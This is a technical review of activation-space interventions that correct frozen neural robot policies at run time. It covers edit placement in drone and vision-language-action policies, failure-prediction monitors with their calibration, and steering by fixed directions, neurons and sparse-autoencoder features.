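# Runtime correction of neural control policies through activation-space interventions

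## Frozen policies, their activations and the control loop

A control policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. On many recent robots, it is a neural network that engineers train once, on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error in a simulator, and then install. A drone policy that performs well on average can still occasionally fly into a pillar, and a robot arm that does its job well may move faster than the people next to it would like. Engineers usually fix such problems with more training, which changes the network's weights, the thousands or billions of numbers that determine how it computes. Activation-space intervention leaves the weights unchanged. A small added module reads the activation, the vector of numbers that one layer passes to the next for the current input, and edits it when the behaviour needs to change. The later layers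 then compute the command from the edited activation.

The idea comes from language models. Around 2023, several groups showed that adding a suitable vector to a language model's activations during generation could change the text it produced, without any retraining. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a steering method for robot arms, cites four precedents: Li and colleagues steered a language model towards truthful answers, Turner and colleagues and Rimsky and colleagues built vectors from the difference between activations on contrasting examples, and Zou and colleagues called the general approach representation engineering. A 2023 experiment did something similar to a small maze-solving network, and work on robots followed in 2025. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), posted on 30 August,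 applied the idea to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Within weeks, *Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an editor for small drones. The paper describes it as the first activation-space intervention on a learned robot policy, but the VLA paper came out slightly earlier.

### The loop, and where the edit goes in

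At each time step the policy receives an observation o, which may include camera images, joint angles or distances to obstacles, and outputs an action u. The robot carries out the action, its surroundings change, and the sensors give the policy a new observation that depends partly on what the robot just did. One complete run on a task is called a rollout. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) represents a rollout as a sequence of input-action pairs.

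Editing a robot policy's activations changes its action and therefore its next observation. That observation changes the next activations and what the added module does with them, so small errors can accumulate. A language model also takes its own earlier words as input, but a robot's actions reach its next input through the physical world, where a mistake such as dropping a cup can't be deleted and regenerated like text.

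Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, a sequel to the drone paper, cut the policy in two at a chosen layer. F is all the computation up to the cut and G is all the computation after it:

x = F(o),  u = G(x)

The module replaces x with an edited x′, and the robot executes u = G(x′). F and G do not change. G alone computes the motor command, so any skill encoded in G is still used.

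G was trained only on activations that F produces, so it may output nonsense when x′ is unlike any of them. G has no check to detect this.

For a small edit δ = x′ − x, the new action is approximately u + J(x)δ, where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of G at x. Because J depends on x, the same δ may lower a gripper in one situation and barely move it in another. Adding a fixed vector therefore relies on the assumption that J varies little over the states that matter. Recomputing δ at every step avoids this assumption but requires a more complicated module.

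### A small drone policy and a large arm policy

Both drone papers build on a navigation policy that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. Each quadrotor runs its own copy. The policy observes the drone's own state and goal, the relative positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours, and a 3 × 3 grid of distances to nearby obstacles. A separate small network encodes each of these three parts. An attention module then combines the neighbour and obstacle codes, and its output, joined to the code for the drone's own state, forms an activation of 30 numbers. One more stage turns this into a second 30-number activation, from which the output layer computes four rotor thrusts. Huang and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, using trial and error in a simulator that rewarded progress towards the goal and penalised collisions. The policy is small enough to run 100 times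 a second on the microcontroller of a Crazyflie, a miniature quadrotor.

Even here, it matters which activation is edited. In the first 30-number activation, the numbers about the drone's own motion are still separate from those about neighbours and obstacles, so an editor can leave the motion numbers unchanged. By the next stage, the network has mixed the two groups.

A VLA is several orders of magnitude larger. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes one that takes as its observation two or three camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint angles. Vision encoders convert each image into tokens, vectors in the same format that the language model uses for pieces of text. The backbone, an open vision-language model called PaliGemma with 3 billion parameters, processes the images and instruction together. A second set of weights, the action expert, has about 300 million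 parameters and handles the joint angles and actions. It draws on the backbone through the attention layers, but image and text tokens cannot attend to action tokens. An edit in the action expert therefore does not change how the policy encodes the scene and the instruction, whereas an edit in the backbone can affect everything downstream.

π0 outputs an action chunk, 50 future actions at once. Predicting chunks in place of single actions can reduce compounding error, according to *Rho* (2026), a later VLA. The robot then executes part of the chunk and asks for a new one. Black and colleagues run 16 actions, or 0.8 seconds, on arms that take 20 commands a second, and 25 actions, or half a second, on robots that take 50. *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses 16-action chunks on one benchmark and replans after eight. Within that interval new camera images have no influence on the commands. An activation editor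 inherits the same blind spot, because there is no new activation to edit until the next prediction starts.

The action expert produces a chunk by flow matching. In training, engineers blend a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε to get (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the velocity A − ε, which points from the noise to the demonstration. At run time, it starts from pure noise and follows its predicted velocity for a few steps, ten in π0, to produce an executable chunk.

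The action expert runs ten times for every chunk, so an edit must target a step as well as a layer. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) applies its edit at one layer in every step, while Lei and colleagues steer π0.5, the successor to π0, only in the last step. In their setup, the action expert has 18 layers, ten steps and ten action tokens, with 1,024 numbers per token. That makes about 1.8 million numbers per prediction, compared with 30 for the drone. Time is also limited. A full π0 prediction takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, including 27 for the ten passes through the action expert, and every monitor or editor adds to that.

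Some VLAs have no action expert. OpenVLA, which several of these studies use, encodes movements as special tokens and generates them one at a time. Its actions depend only on the backbone's final layer, as Buurmeijer and colleagues note, while the action expert of a flow-matching VLA can draw on every layer.

### Why leave the weights alone

The hardware cost of retraining is the most obvious reason to keep a policy frozen, and probably the weakest. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, says its models need over 8 GB of graphics memory to run and over 70 GB for full fine-tuning. One data-centre card can supply that, and a lighter form of fine-tuning needs only 22.5 GB. Diminishing returns may matter more. Das and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that a reinforcement-learning policy that already performs well on average gains little from further optimisation, and they report that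 retraining and architectural changes had not fixed their base policy's remaining failures.

Fine-tuning can also erase old skills. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on five real single-arm tasks in sequence. It then averaged 31.4 points out of 100 across the five tasks, compared with 86.9 for the baseline, and scored zero on the second task. When they mixed stored demonstrations of the earlier tasks into the training, the average was 97.2. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulation. Without old data, π0's success on earlier tasks fell by about 70 percentage points on one task suite. Replaying a fifth of the old data removed the loss, and replaying 2 per cent limited it to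 roughly 10 to 20 points on average. Forgetting is therefore a good reason to freeze a policy when the old training data are unavailable, as they are to someone who has only downloaded the weights, but a fairly weak reason for a team that kept its data.

That leaves validation, which seems to me the wrong thing to skimp on and is certainly slow.

Changing a policy's weights changes the policy, so every behaviour tested before needs testing again. Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleEvals* that 100 rollouts on a real arm take about four hours of human work with manual resets and human grading, and five minutes with their automated alternative. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a robotics competition, describes teams that had only a few chances a day to run their policy on the hardware. They could compare predicted with recorded actions offline, but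 that comparison misses compounding errors, contact and recovery.

Test results for the base policy do not automatically apply once an editor is added, even if the weights are frozen. In the 2025 drone system, the trajectory is identical to the base policy's until the first edit, so earlier tests still cover every flight without an edit. From the first edit onwards, the robot runs G on inputs that those tests never included. The 2026 drone system does not match the base policy exactly even when the editor changes nothing, because it passes the activation through a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites a vector as a few active features and then reconstructs it, and the reconstruction differs slightly from the original.

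These interventions require reading and overwriting activations in the middle of a computation, which in practice means having the model's weights and code. Häon and colleagues could attach a small function to a layer of OpenVLA, but for π0 they rewrote the layer's code to accept the edit as an extra input. Physical Intelligence has released π0's code and weights, which helps explain why its models recur in this research. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* is available only to trusted testers.

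### Places to intervene, and the parts of a system

Activations are one of four places where someone can change a frozen policy's behaviour while it runs.

| Place | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instruction or subtask that the policy receives | Text input |
| Activation | The vector passing between two layers | Weights and running code |
| Sampling | The starting noise, the denoising path, or the choice among several candidate chunks | The sampling procedure |
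| Action | The command, after the policy has computed it | Output only |

Prompts work only as far as the policy responds to them, so *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains a VLA to accept a wider range of commands. Sampling can also be used to steer the policy because the starting noise determines the whole chunk once the observation, weights and solver settings are given, as *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) explains. Some methods fall between categories. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) feed a user's input into the action tokens of a VLA that generates its movements token by token, which is somewhere between sampling and action.

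A system that edits activations combines four parts. A monitor reads the activation and estimates a quantity such as the risk of a collision. A gate uses that estimate to determine whether to edit the activation at the current step. An editor computes the new activation, and a constraint limits how far it may depart from what the policy normally produces. If x is the original activation, E the editor and C the constraint, the resulting activation is x′ = C(E(x)) when the gate is open and x′ = x when it is closed.

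In the 2025 drone system, the monitor is a small classifier that labels each activation safe or unsafe. The gate opens once the module has collected three consecutive unsafe activations. From these, the editor, a recurrent network, predicts what the activation would look like a few steps closer to a crash. Das and colleagues reasoned that an exaggerated danger signal would make the frozen policy swerve earlier. The edit changes only the activation values that represent neighbours and obstacles.

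Other designs combine the parts or reduce one to almost nothing. Buurmeijer and colleagues estimate a quantity such as gripper height with a linear function of the activation. If the estimate leaves a permitted interval, they apply the smallest shift that brings it back; otherwise they do nothing. Lei and colleagues use their classifiers before the task to choose where to edit the activations and in which direction. During the task their gate stays open, and the edit's length is a fixed fraction of the activation's length. In the real-world trials of *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a human operator serves as both monitor and gate, watching the robot and switching the edit on after the robot has committed to a wrong turn or got stuck in a loop.

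## Detecting coming failure from internal activations

To do without a human operator, a gate needs a monitor that can tell from the policy's activations that a run is going wrong.

### From recorded runs to an alarm

Developers start by running the base policy many times without edits. They save the activation at a chosen layer whenever the policy computes an action, and note whether each run succeeded. Then they label the individual steps. A natural label is whether a failure follows within H steps. If a run fails at step t_fail, then

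y_t = 1 when t_fail − H ≤ t ≤ t_fail, and y_t = 0 at earlier steps and throughout successful runs.

A short horizon H leaves little time to act, and a long one labels many steps as "failure" when nothing has gone wrong yet.

The next step is to train a classifier on these activations. The simplest is logistic regression, s_t = σ(w·x_t + b), where x_t is the activation and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until s_t is high where y_t = 1 and low elsewhere. Many monitors instead use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. This memory can help detect a stuck arm, for example, because thirty nearly identical activations in a row suggest a problem even though any one of them may look harmless.

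Neighbouring steps of a run are so similar that a classifier can score well on randomly held-out steps just by recognising the run. Developers therefore assign whole runs to either training or testing. Holding out whole tasks makes a harder test. The alarm goes off at the first step where s_t reaches a threshold h.

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs with at least one alarm, and the detection rate is the share of failed runs with at least one. Lowering the threshold h raises both. The area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC on whole runs does not measure warning time, the gap between the alarm and the failure, so an alarm after the cup has hit the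 floor counts as much as one before the robot drops it.

### SAFE

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built an early failure detector for VLAs and tested it on tasks absent from its training data. SAFE takes the activations of the policy's final layer, just before the policy decodes them into actions, and condenses them into one vector per prediction. One version scores each vector with a two-layer network and adds up the scores over the run. The other uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Each version adds less than a millisecond to a prediction.

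SAFE has no horizon H, so it labels every step of a failed run 1, including the early steps where the robot may be doing fine. Park, Li and colleagues object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that copying a run's outcome to all its steps obscures where in the run the signal lies.

Gu and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST (a version of π0 that generates actions as tokens) in simulation on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tabletop tasks. Each policy attempted each task 50 times, and three of the tasks were used only for testing. They also collected 800 runs of a reproduction of π0 on eight tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv. The real-robot data came from π0-FAST on a Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks.

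In LIBERO, the simulator stops a run when the robot succeeds but lets failures continue to the time limit, so a monitor could separate successes from failures perfectly just by counting steps. Gu and colleagues prevented this by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUC.

On unseen tasks, the two-layer version of SAFE reached an AUC of 0.73 for OpenVLA, 0.80 for π0-FAST, 0.73 for π0 and 0.85 in SimplerEnv. Its average was 0.78, against 0.74 for the best simple alternative, which checks whether the current activation is closer to stored activations from failed runs or from successful ones. For π0 on LIBERO-10, however, both versions of SAFE scored below a method that uses no activations (0.75). That method samples ten action chunks and measures how much their gripper commands disagree.

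On the real arm, no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures on these more varied tasks have less in common. The shared "failure zone" they described in π0-FAST's activation space in simulation doesn't carry over well to the real arm.

### Training on the steps before the failure

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of labels affects early warning. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, reads one layer of the policy's backbone, layer 18 in π0.5 and layer 16 in NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. It separately averages the tokens from each of two cameras and from the instruction, joins the three averages into a 6,144-number vector, and passes the sequence of vectors through an LSTM. One output estimates the risk of failure and another estimates the kind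 of failure.

Podolinsky and colleagues collected 3,180 simulated runs, 1,537 of them failures, and 399 runs on a real Kinova arm, 254 of them failures. They used Gemini, Google's AI model, to mark on the videos when each failure began, defined as the moment when the responsible mistake becomes apparent or when a human operator would take over. They counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than that moment. Their score is the area under the curve of early detections against false alarms, for false-alarm rates up to 40 per cent, scaled so that a perfect monitor gets 100. A monitor that flagged failures in time only as often as it flagged successes would get 20.

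The table gives this score for four ways of labelling failed runs, on simulated tasks held out from training. "New combinations" means familiar skills with an unfamiliar mix of objects and locations.

| Steps labelled as failure | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the failure; later steps left out | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Only the last 2.4 seconds before the failure; later steps left out | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
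| The whole run, as in SAFE | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| From 2.4 seconds before the failure to the end | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

It makes sense that leaving out the steps after a failure improves the score, since they train the monitor to recognise a dropped object or a stalled arm, which is little help in predicting a failure. More surprisingly, the standard horizon label in the second row scores lower than labelling everything before the failure. One possible reason is that the scene already looks difficult in the first frame. A monitor trained with the top row's labels can learn this, whereas the horizon label marks those frames as safe. Learning this would produce earlier alarms, but an alarm triggered by a difficult scene is little help in deciding which movement to change. On LIBERO-10 the choice of label mattered less, and with π0.5 the whole-run label even scored slightly higher on unseen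 tasks.

The abstract reports early detection up to 30 per cent better than the strongest learned baseline. This figure comes from the new skills, where VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and SAFE's LSTM version scored 30.1. SAFE's other version nearly matched VLA-TuG on new combinations (46.2 against 47.0) and beat it on new tasks (42.3 against 40.2). On the real arm, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE 25.1, both not far above 20, and SAFE scored higher when the marked failure times were moved one second later. The score also doesn't measure how many seconds of warning a detector gives, since an alarm that coincides with the failure still counts as early.

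Predicting the kind of failure is harder. Podolinsky and colleagues started with ten kinds, such as a missed grasp, a wrong destination or no progress, and merged the rare ones, which left seven in simulation. At the first alarm on unseen tasks, the monitor identified the right kind 20 to 26 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent by chance. The right kind was among its top three predictions 56 to 60 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent by chance. On the real arm, its top prediction was right 22 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. If each kind of failure needs its own correction, a system relying on these predictions would usually apply the wrong one first.

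Podolinsky and colleagues nevertheless show what such a system could look like. When the score crosses the threshold, the policy pauses and a simple rule chooses a recovery move. For a predicted wrong destination or bad placement, the rule shifts the gripper a small distance towards the goal. For a missed grasp, it shifts the gripper sideways, perpendicular to its recent motion. For anything else, the policy plans again from where it is. In one simulated run, the policy was about to drop a bowl into the wrong compartment of a dish drainer, and after a nudge to the left it used the correct one. Podolinsky and colleagues illustrate a similar nudge on the real arm with a mushroom the gripper would otherwise miss. They give no success rate for these selected demonstrations, and the nudges move the robot directly without editing any activation.

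### How much time an alarm leaves

A warning can come before the visible failure and still be too late for the robot to recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured warning time relative to this point of no return. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10, where it succeeded in 51.6 per cent of runs, and held out 95 runs for testing. For the test runs that failed, they restored saved simulator states around the alarm and around sudden rises in predicted risk, then let the policy continue four times from each state with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the earliest tested state for which every continuation failed, both from that state and from all later tested states.

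The monitor is a set of logistic regressions, one per time step, on activations averaged over the previous 40 steps. It uses the activations either raw or encoded by a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. Over all held-out steps, the two forms did about equally well, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.81. Before the point of no return, the AUC was 0.71 for the sparse features and 0.65 for the raw activations, but this comparison rests on only 25 failures and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

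| Risk threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

LIBERO runs at 20 steps a second, so 70 steps last 3.5 seconds, which is plenty of time for an editor that acts at every prediction. The harder problem is that a monitor strict enough to leave most successful runs alone catches only a third of failures while the policy can still recover. But the point of no return applies only to the unedited policy. In one run the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave, and a little randomness occasionally freed it. An edit that changes the policy's actions might likewise save runs that the base policy can't.

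Rogers and colleagues also looked for individual features associated with success or failure. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, typically with the arm almost motionless next to its target. Feature 1578 was most active while the arm carried an object to the basket, and 28 of its top 30 runs succeeded. Several other features look less predictive once task difficulty is considered. Three of the strongest failure features had all their top runs in a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove, which OpenVLA fails 88 per cent of the time. A feature that responded only to moka pots would have about 26 failures in its top 30 runs, compared with 29 for these three.

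### Tri-Info and transfer between policies

A classifier fitted to one policy's activations is usually useless for another policy, whose layers encode things differently. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, tried to get around this by measuring statistical relationships between activations and ignoring their absolute position. Their detector looks at a sliding window of about 30 steps and estimates three quantities:

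- H(A_t), the entropy of the actions, or how varied they are
- I(A_t; A_{t+1}), the mutual information between consecutive actions, or how well one predicts the next
- I(S_t, S_{t+1}; A_t), the mutual information between an action and the change of state around it

Here S and A stand for activations that represent the state and the action. A small network first compresses each to seven numbers. A separate recurrent network then turns each of the three quantities into a failure probability, and the detector averages these probabilities. Action entropy collapses when the robot freezes and rises when it drifts erratically. The link between actions and changes of state weakens when the robot carries on as if holding an object it never grasped. Yang and colleagues checked these patterns on 20 annotated failures of each type.

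The Tri-Info experiments used 3,065 runs of six policies, 705 of them failures, from two simulated benchmarks and from simulated and real ALOHA arms. When training and test runs came from the same policy and environment, Tri-Info and SAFE had similar balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm), at 0.83 and 0.82, but SAFE had a clearly higher AUC, 0.91 against 0.82. Tri-Info did better on transfer. When the detectors were trained on π0 and tested on π0.5, Tri-Info reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, while SAFE reached 0.50, which is chance. When transferred from simulated π0.5 runs to a different policy on a real arm, Tri-Info reached 0.82, and SAFE could not run because the activations had a different size.

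Transfer still requires unlabelled runs from the new policy to fit the compression network, and Yang and colleagues included the test runs in the data they used to fit it. When they gave SAFE the same compressed activations, its AUC on one transfer to a real arm rose from 0.61 to 0.86, above Tri-Info's 0.81, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.53. SAFE's scores ranked the runs well, but their level had shifted, so the old threshold no longer worked.

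### Conformal thresholds

Most of these monitors set their threshold by conformal prediction, a method that turns scores from past successful runs into a limit on false alarms. The simplest version, which Podolinsky and colleagues use for their main comparison, takes the maximum score of each of n successful calibration runs. For a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these maxima, with

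k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and a limit of 10 per cent, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest maximum. Now suppose a new run succeeds, and that it resembles the calibration runs in the sense that all 100 are equally likely to have come in any order. Its maximum is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. Only the top ten places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 in 100. This argument needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. It does need enough runs, and with the 12 to 14 calibration successes that Podolinsky and colleagues had on the real arm, no finite threshold can guarantee less than about 7 per cent.

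SAFE uses a variant whose threshold changes during a run. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin, sized so that a successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α. Tri-Info sets its threshold at the (1 − α) quantile for each moment separately, which is a weaker condition because a long run has many chances to cross it. Yang and colleagues also calibrated on successful runs that they had used to train the detector. At a nominal false-alarm limit of 10 per cent, the detector flagged 42 per cent of successful runs, with the first alarm after 5.5 per cent of the run on average. At a nominal limit of 1 per cent, it flagged 9 per cent of successful runs, with the first alarm after 16 per cent of the run.

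A correct conformal limit on the false-alarm rate holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With a limit of 10 per cent and one set of 99 calibration runs, the true rate will typically be between about 7 and 13 per cent. In trials by Podolinsky and colleagues on familiar tasks, the maximum-score method had an average false-alarm rate of 9.3 per cent for a limit of 10 per cent and 19.2 per cent for a limit of 20 per cent, roughly as guaranteed. They criticise the method because it met its limit in only 57 to 71 per cent of these trials, but a guarantee on the average allows individual trials to exceed the limit.

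Their preferred alternative, Learn-then-Test, gives a stronger guarantee. With 90 per cent confidence, the chosen threshold keeps false alarms within the limit and achieves a minimum rate of early detection. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none. With a 10 per cent false-alarm limit, it returned no threshold in any of the 14 trials. With a 20 per cent limit, it certified a threshold in half of them, with a guaranteed early-detection rate of just 35 per cent.

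All these guarantees depend on new runs resembling the calibration runs, so they can fail on new tasks. On unseen tasks, the maximum-score threshold had a false-alarm rate of 37 per cent, against a limit of 20 per cent. SAFE's false-alarm rate exceeded its limit on three of five benchmarks.

Editing activations breaks the assumption in another way, though not immediately. Until the gate triggers the first edit, the robot runs the base policy, so the limit on a first false alarm holds. After that, the monitor reads activations that the editor has changed or that come from situations the edited policy caused, and the calibration set contains neither. A falling score may then mean that the robot has recovered, or only that the edit has moved the activation out of the region that the monitor scores as likely failure. If the edit is always on, the guarantee is lost from the first step. Developers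 can recalibrate on successful runs recorded with the editor active, but the threshold determines when the editor acts, so changing it changes those runs too.

### From reading a failure to correcting it

Even if a monitor can predict a failure from a layer's activations, editing those activations may not prevent it.

For a linear monitor with score w·x + b, the smallest edit to the activation x that lowers the score by c is δ = −c w/‖w‖². To a first approximation, this edit changes the action by Jδ = −c Jw/‖w‖², where J is the Jacobian of the action with respect to the activation. If Jw = 0, the edit lowers the monitor's score without correcting the action. This is a realistic risk for a final-layer monitor such as SAFE on π0, because only a linear map remains between that layer and the predicted velocity. The map reduces about a thousand numbers per action to a few dozen at most, so most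 directions in the activation have no effect on the velocity, and nothing in the monitor's training prevents w from lying along them. The same risk applies to probes for quantities such as gripper height.

The monitor may also be detecting a consequence of the failure. Rogers and colleagues take their activations from OpenVLA's first layer, averaged over the image tokens, so much of the monitor's input is probably just what the camera shows. For example, an arm hovering motionless beside a pot is visible in the image. Suppressing the feature that represents it would change the policy's representation of the scene, but there is little reason to expect that to make the arm close its gripper. Rogers and colleagues call these features markers of outcomes rather than causes. They also found that 83 per cent of the sudden jumps in predicted risk came after the chance of recovery had almost disappeared,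 and that the earlier jumps did not coincide with any unusual loss of recoverability.

Tri-Info gives another reason for doubt. Yang and colleagues replaced the internal activations with the executed commands and measured joint angles, which are visible from outside the policy. Within the same policy and environment, balanced accuracy fell only from 0.881 to 0.880, and the internal activations helped only on transfer. If the robot's movements already reveal the failure, detecting it in an activation too is weak evidence that the fault originates there.

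Even a monitor that detects a real cause of failure is a poor guide to editing the activations. A frozen robot arm needs more varied actions and an erratic one needs steadier actions, but both raise the same risk score, so no single edit direction can correct both.

To find out, one could restore a saved state from before the point of no return, continue several times with the edit and several times without it, and compare the success rates. Rogers and colleagues already have most of the apparatus for this. A third set of continuations, with a random edit of the same size, would show whether the direction matters or whether any disturbance would free the arm. None of the four groups edited an activation, so their results leave the question open. The answer hardly matters for use as a gate, because a gate only has to open early enough and on the right runs, and the edit can come from somewhere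 else.

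## Adding a fixed direction and adjusting its strength by feedback

The simplest edit adds the same vector to the activation every time the policy runs:

x′ = x + αv

Someone chooses the direction v in advance, and the number α sets how far to push along it. The hard part is finding v.

Developers who have recordings of two sets of runs, such as fast and slow ones, can compute v by averaging the activations in each set and subtracting the slow average from the fast one. Setting α = 1 then moves the average activation of the slow runs to that of the fast runs, so α has a natural scale.

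The network's own weights are another source. A transformer, the architecture behind language models and VLAs, contains feed-forward blocks whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

Σᵢ mᵢ(x) wᵢ,

where mᵢ(x) is the current activation of neuron i and wᵢ is that neuron's output vector. A language model picks its next word by comparing its final activation with one vector per word in its vocabulary. The same comparison with wᵢ gives a list of the words that neuron i promotes. If "fast" and "quick" come top, wᵢ is a candidate for v, and finding it took no robot data at all.

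A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a dictionary of candidate directions, because it reconstructs an activation by adding up one fixed vector per active feature. Researchers don't have to name a concept beforehand, but they do have to look through a lot of robot footage to work out what each feature responds to.

### The maze network

The maze experiment in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) has better controls than most of the later work on robots. It used a network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained to find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

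Halfway through this network, the activation consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, 32,768 in all. In 11 of the grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the policy used these grids, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with those from a different maze. They then checked the policy's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed that move in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The 11 per cent is a baseline for how often a swap changes the move for reasons unrelated to the cheese's position.

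Mini and colleagues then set one number in one grid to +5.5, at the position where they wanted the policy to go. The policy often went there and ignored the real cheese. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to it. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with one edited grid and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also represent the cheese's position somewhere else.

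Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with and without cheese and taking the difference between the activations. Subtracting this vector made the policy behave much as if the cheese were gone, but adding it did not make the policy seek cheese more. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the policy to that corner, while subtracting it had no effect. A direction that works for α = 1 therefore need not work in reverse for α = −1, so developers have to test both.

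### Neurons that promote "slow" and "fast"

Häon and colleagues looked for neurons in VLAs that promote words about movement. They first checked that robot training leaves such associations in place. In a random sample of ten neurons per layer, recognisable patterns among the top 30 words were about as common in π0 as in the original PaliGemma. They then chose clusters of neurons with related words and fixed each neuron's activation at a constant α. This changes the output of the block by

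δ = Σ (α − mᵢ(x)) wᵢ,

summed over the cluster, so the size of the push depends on how active the neurons already were. It also means that α = 0 silences the neurons, which is different from leaving them alone.

In simulation, Häon and colleagues ran OpenVLA on the ten long LIBERO tasks with clusters of 10 or 20 neurons and values of α from 2 to 20. The gripper's displacement was on average 28 per cent larger with "fast" clusters than with "slow" ones. The standardised difference varied widely between settings, from −0.09 (almost no effect) to 1.42. They reported no success rates, and displacement alone doesn't show whether the robot was still performing the task, because an arm moving erratically can also cover a lot of distance.

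For the tests on a real UR5 arm, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on two sets of their own recordings. One had 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, split equally between low, medium and high carrying heights. The other had 120 demonstrations of putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions did not include height or speed, so any link between the word "low" and a low movement had to come from the model itself. Each edit set six neurons to 10. For comparison, they did ten runs each with the policy unedited, with six random neurons set to 10, and with a word such as "low" added to the instruction.

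The "low" edit gave the lowest carrying heights and the "slow" edit the smallest movements. Both edits had more effect than changing the instruction, and editing random neurons had almost none. With the "high" and "fast" edits, the robot moved much as it did under the unedited policy. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy's normal movement may already count as high and fast. This would be another case where a concept can be steered in only one direction.

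These results need two qualifications. The random control was a single draw of six neurons, kept for the whole evaluation, and another six might have had a larger effect. In the speed test, every variant's actions were computed at each step, but the robot executed only those of the unedited policy. The "slow" edit therefore reduced the commanded movement in situations that the unedited policy had created. The test doesn't show whether an arm controlled by the edited policy would have placed the seal on the plate or slowed down and got stuck. In the height test, the robot did execute the edited actions.

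Matching neurons to words also requires the policy to have an output vocabulary. OpenVLA and π0-FAST have one, but the action expert of π0 outputs velocities. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* cautions that tools built for language models can produce plausible numbers on VLAs even when those numbers are no longer meaningful. Still, the associations can hold when the type of output changes. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* applied the same technique to DualVLN, whose movements come from a separate diffusion model. With neurons for "forward" set to 10 and neurons for "turn" set to −10, left turns fell by 19 per cent, but right turns fell by less than 1 per cent, and the test covered only five episodes.

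### Adding a sparse feature

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on several layers of π0.5. They looked for general features, which respond to the same event in many tasks, because a direction that represents one particular scene is of little use for steering. In layer 5 of the backbone, only 32 of 2,044 features were classified as general in the version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, and 104 of 2,046 in the version fine-tuned on DROID, a large and varied collection of real-robot recordings. Most of the others responded to particular scenes or demonstrations. These counts are approximate because they come from a classifier fitted to 30 hand-labelled features.

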